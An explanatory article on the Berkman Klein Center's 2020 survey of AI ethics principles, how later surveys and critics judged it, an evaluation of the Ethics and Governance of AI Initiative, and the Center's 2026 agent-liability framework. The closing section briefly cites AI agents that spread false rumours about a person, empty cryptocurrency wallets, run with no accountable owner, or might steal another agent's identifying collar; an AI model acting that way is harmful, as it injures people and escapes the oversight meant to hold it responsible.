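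One document in the sample, the Asilomar principles, deals explicitly with longer-term issues in five of its 23 principles. The principles came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The longer-term principles call for planning around catastrophic or existential risks and for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. They also state that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

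None of the 47 principles specifically covers Asilomar's concern for all of humanity, which Fjeld and colleagues discuss under "consideration of long-term effects," one of the five principles in professional responsibility. Under that principle, people who design and deploy AI should think about its likely impact, including in the distant future. It is broad enough to cover both a warning about human extinction and a request that engineers consider how their product might affect society in twenty years. A reader would have to go back to the documents to find out how many governments and companies shared Asilomar's concern.

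This was a reasonable choice for a general survey, because most of the documents were about systems already in use and a category for superintelligence might have been nearly empty. But it means the finding of consensus has little bearing on how to control very advanced AI.

### A "normative core"

The report's evidence for a growing consensus is that the more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes. Fjeld and colleagues took this as a sign that the conversation was beginning to converge, at least among the kinds of organisations that write such documents. They suggested that the themes might be the "normative core" of an approach to AI based on principles.

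The trend is probably real, but it has more than one possible explanation. Anyone writing a document in 2019 could read everything published since 2016, and an organisation that doesn't want to look careless has a good reason to include every heading that others have used. In June 2019, the G20 group of large economies copied in full the principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted the month before. The report counts the two as separate documents. Ryan Budish of the Center belonged to the expert group that had proposed principles to the OECD, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *In Principle and in Practice* (2020).

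Counting the OECD and G20 principles as one document would barely change the percentages. It would affect the trend more, because there were few documents in any one year, and a second copy of a recent text looks like another author reaching the same view. The G20 includes countries outside the OECD, such as China and India, and their endorsement is also a sort of agreement, though they were endorsing a text that others had written.

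The evidence supports the conclusion that, by 2019, the prominent organisations in the sample had come to share a list of topics that a statement on AI should address. It offers much less support for the idea that they had agreed on what to do about those topics. The report's summary describes the study as having "uncovered a growing consensus," but a few lines later it includes the hope of pushing a "fractured, global conversation" towards consensus.

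Principled Artificial Intelligence warns that its sampling was subjective and that views were likely to keep changing. It also cautions that a document that covers more themes is not necessarily better, because principles have to suit the place and the organisation they are for. A hospital's principles, for example, might properly cover privacy at length and leave out open government procurement. According to the report, principles would be no more than "gently persuasive" unless laws, policies and everyday professional practice backed them up.

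Fjeld was blunter in an article for the magazine Fast Company that month. She wrote that giving too much weight to technology companies' views on regulation was like asking a fox for advice on henhouse security. The Berkman Klein Center's *Google and Microsoft shouldn’t decide how technology is regulated* (2020) quotes a passage in which she compared AI principles to a map that regulators should have on the table, but added that "even a perfect map doesn't make the journey for you." She wanted policymakers to move on to real-world measures soon.

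## How the report and the Initiative were judged afterwards

The Center's team found one theme, fairness, in all 36 of its documents, but two larger surveys found no principle that every document shared. The earlier survey, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, came out seven months before the Center's final report. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich collected 84 documents for it. The ETH Zurich team and the Center's team mostly agreed on which subjects came up often, but their figures were quite different.

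| Subject | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 100% | 81% |
| Privacy | 97% | 56% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 97% | 71% |
| Transparency | 94% | 87% |
| Safety, or avoiding harm | 81% | 71% |

Part of the difference comes from how the teams found their documents. The Center chose a varied set of prominent documents, while Jobin and colleagues tried to find everything. They started from four web pages that listed such documents, went through up to 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, and then checked the reference lists of what they had found. Their search included some narrow documents, such as a statement by radiologists and an American plan for research spending, whose authors had less reason to cover every subject.

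The teams also defined their categories differently. One of the Zurich researchers tagged every relevant passage without a fixed list, producing 3,457 tags. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethics into 11 principles. They put the right to challenge a decision under justice and fairness, whereas the Center had put it under accountability. They also put consent under freedom and autonomy rather than privacy, which may explain some of the large gap on privacy.

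On fairness, however, the Center's 100% is probably a result of its sample, and a few dozen more documents would have lowered it. Differences between the categories can't explain the gap. The Zurich category was probably broader, since it included redress and access to AI, yet 16 of the 84 documents mentioned nothing in it.

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, reviewed 116 documents and again found no principle common to all of them. They reused the categories from their earlier survey, so their review is not a fully independent check.

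The largest of these surveys, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), came from Brazil and covered 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members each read a share of the documents, and one person then rechecked all 200 to apply the same standard throughout. The team's starting list of principles included fair competition, which was not among the Center's 47. They credited Fjeld and colleagues with being among the first to include Latin American documents, but argued against choosing documents by popularity when looking for a worldwide consensus. They also complained that none of the earlier teams they discussed had released data in a form that would let others repeat the work.

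Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* reported that most of the 200 documents endorsed privacy, transparency and accountability, and that very few mentioned truthfulness or children's rights. The Center's main topics were therefore also common in a sample more than five times as large. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also concluded that the frameworks, taken together, show a consensus.

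The reviews disagree more about long-term risks. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares the earlier surveys, including a 2018 study of 27 documents by Zeng and colleagues that had a separate category for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. But Thilo Hagendorff, whose small survey Corrêa and colleagues describe, criticised the documents for hardly discussing such risks.

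### Objections to the finding

Two documents can use the same word and mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents made developers responsible for AI, while others named designers, institutions or the whole industry. A few differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. On transparency, data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly preferred technical solutions.

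Corrêa and colleagues take a sharper example from the Center's report. As they read it, a 2018 Chinese white paper allowed that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about data collection to give real consent. Both documents discuss privacy, but a company that followed the first could easily violate the second.

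Principles can also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them leaves people with less control over their personal data. The Center's lawyers had faced this conflict over data on race.

This objection weakens the report's headline more than its contents. Fjeld and colleagues described many of these differences themselves, which Corrêa and colleagues considered one of the best things about their work. A reader who saw only the chart and the words "growing consensus" would have missed the differences.

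Critics also complained that nobody enforces the principles. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in 2019 that medicine can work from principles because doctors share an aim, have a long professional tradition and proven methods, and answer to courts and licensing bodies. AI developers, he argued, had little of this. Luke Munn went further in a 2022 article, "The Uselessness of AI Ethics," calling the principles meaningless and toothless, and a distraction from more useful work such as auditing.

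*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* cites Mittelstadt for the claim that there is little evidence the documents changed how anyone designs AI. His 2019 paper is weak support, because many of the documents were only a year or two old when he wrote it. But as late as 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reported that the documents had never converged on how to put any of the principles into practice.

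Fjeld and colleagues had already called principles a starting place for governance, and they expected laws and professional practice to do the rest. Some of this has happened. One of the Center's 47 principles was that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. In 2019 a company could promise this and then do nothing, but Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now makes it a legal duty and also requires that AI-generated content be marked.

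This counts against the worry that principles would keep governments from legislating. That worry was reasonable in 2020, when Ienca and Vayena warned that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules. But it does not show that the documents led to the law, and Munn could reply that only the law has any effect.

Human rights lawyers instead questioned the need for new principles when treaties and courts already existed. Ienca and Vayena found that nearly half of the 116 documents they studied neither recommended promoting human rights nor warned against violating them. The Center reported a higher share of documents that mentioned human rights, 64%, but it included passing mentions, which Ienca and Vayena left out.

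Fjeld and colleagues largely agreed with this complaint. But human rights law would not be enough on its own, because the treaties mainly bind governments. If a private bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person will usually still need a national law to rely on.

### Who used the report

At least one public body made documented use of the Center's report. Ienca and Vayena wrote their survey for a committee of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, and the report was one of four sources they searched for documents. They used it as a list and took their categories from work done in Zurich. Still, the committee was examining whether Europe needed a binding agreement on AI, and the Council opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024.

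Other researchers took more from the report. Corrêa and colleagues, for instance, borrowed the idea of grouping principles into themes. Madhulika Srikumar, one of the report's five authors, went on to lead work on AI safety at the Partnership on AI, which Ochigame had accused of weakening criticism of pretrial scores.

### The 2022 evaluation

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to find out what the whole Initiative had achieved. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents and interviewed 30 people, of whom 25 were grantees, three came from the Center and the Media Lab, and two were outsiders. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight replied.

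The Initiative had never set out how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its goals afterwards. Because the results were already known, it was hard for the Initiative to fall short of those goals. Most of the people describing the successes were also grantees. Etulain and colleagues acknowledged that most of the examples of informing policy had been offered by grantees or inferred by the evaluators, and that nobody had measured them. They thought they might have undercounted the influence as a result, but they could just as easily have overstated it.

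Grantees produced more than 250 publications and worked on 21 AI products. The evaluators checked citations for a random sample of 45 papers and found that 31% had five or fewer, while 33% had at least 100. The most cited had 985. That is a good record for academic research, although with so small a sample the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Influence outside universities is harder to establish. Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing decision-makers, and ten linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. These examples vary a lot in quality:

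- Amazon added tests for bias to its machine learning software and published an article crediting research from the Oxford Internet Institute, which Mittelstadt had co-written.
- A New Jersey court cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation's work, and a federal court in Pennsylvania then cited the New Jersey ruling.
- Mozilla said its fellows had contributed to Pinterest's and Twitter's bans on political advertising, but admitted that it was difficult to attribute the changes directly.
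- The Media Lab's Gobo project, which let people adjust how algorithms filtered their social media, took a Facebook post titled "Why Am I Seeing This?" as a sign that the company was paying attention.

In the first two cases, the organisation that was influenced said so itself, and more of the evidence should have come from such organisations. Seven grantees, which together received about $1.4 million, reported only their publications or prototypes.

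The two anchor institutions had also promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics, but Etulain and colleagues found no official effort to bring the funded projects together and no lasting collaboration between the Center and the Media Lab. Some interviewees thought a community had formed anyway, while others thought computer scientists and social scientists had remained largely separate. The field did grow quickly. The organisers of the FAT ML conference had planned to keep an up-to-date bibliography of research on the subject, but within a year there was too much to list.

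The evaluators also criticised how the money was distributed, with 80% going to academic institutions. They recommended that future funders survey the field before choosing grantees, consider limiting how many grants one type of organisation can receive, and decide at the start how to measure success.

### A counterweight to industry?

By 2019, academic computer scientists were warning that universities could not match the computing power of companies like Google and Facebook. The evaluators, Etulain and colleagues, accepted that donors could never match industry's spending either, but they defended the basic idea of the fund. They thought that universities and campaign groups could still inform the public and influence policy, and that the case for a counterweight to industry might be even stronger in 2022 because the field had become larger and more complicated.

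The fund spent less than $5 million a year, so it could not have competed with the companies at building AI. It was better suited to paying for work they had no reason to fund, such as lawsuits and investigative journalism, where a few hundred thousand dollars could achieve a lot.

Some of the Initiative's influence depended on the companies' cooperation, which made it a weaker counterweight to them. In 2018, people from the Center and the Media Lab attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg to discuss content moderation before congressional testimony. Facebook later adopted the Center's teaching materials on AI and had them translated into more than 30 languages. Grantees told the evaluators that confidentiality agreements, or fear of losing access, sometimes stopped them from describing what they had changed.

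### Did the Center shape the OECD principles?

The Center told the evaluators that its guidance to an OECD expert group had resulted in the AI principles that 42 countries adopted. Etulain and colleagues described the link as tentative.

The evaluation's only source for this claim is a progress report that the Center wrote in January 2019. The OECD adopted the principles that May, so the progress report may be evidence that the Center gave advice, but not of what came of it. Ryan Budish of the Center belonged to the expert group, which makes some influence likely. Showing more would require comparing the drafts and finding wording that came from the Center. The evaluation doesn't make this comparison, so "contributed to" would be fairer than "resulted in."

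The claim also creates a problem for the 2020 report, which counted the OECD principles and the G20's copy of them as two of its 36 documents. If the Center helped write the principles, it was partly measuring its own influence when it found that they agreed with the other documents.

Other documents in the sample also had links to the Center or the fund. The Center reported influencing Germany's AI strategy through its advice to the German Digital Council, and Access Now said its grant from the fund had helped it promote the Toronto Declaration on equality and machine learning. The 36 documents were therefore less independent of one another, and of the Center, than a reader might assume from the percentages. The consensus may still be real, since people who talk to each other can come to agree.

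### The Center's AI work in 2025 and 2026

The Center has continued to work on AI, according to the project list in its *Ethics and Governance of AI*. In December 2025 it published work on a dashboard that helps people examine the inner workings of AI models. In July 2026 it started a research initiative on AI and young people's safety.

Its main interest now is AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer and adviser to the Center, worked with Zittrain and Josh Joseph, the Center's chief AI scientist, to develop a way of classifying agents. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts them by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them, as the law might sort dogs and wolves.

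| | Someone is responsible | Nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline refused to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock expects that some agents will have no owner a court could hold liable, either because thousands of layers of agents separate them from any person or because their owners set them running and forgot about them. He, Zittrain and Joseph also gave detailed comments on the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Like the documents in the 2020 report, the constitution sets out principles, but it is meant to shape how the AI system itself behaves.

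On 20 November 2026 the Center announced a framework based on the dog comparison, called the New Charter of the AI Forest after a medieval English law. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), an agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" identifying the owner and describing what the agent can do. An agent without an owner could incorporate, much as a company does, and would need assets or insurance to cover any harm before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues think ownerless agents may choose to do this because they would otherwise be shut out.

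Unlike most of the principles in the 2020 report, this plan addresses who pays when something goes wrong. It will work only if websites agree to turn away agents without collars and the collars are hard to forge. Wolves are harder to handle because an agent that can break into a wallet may also be able to steal another agent's collar.
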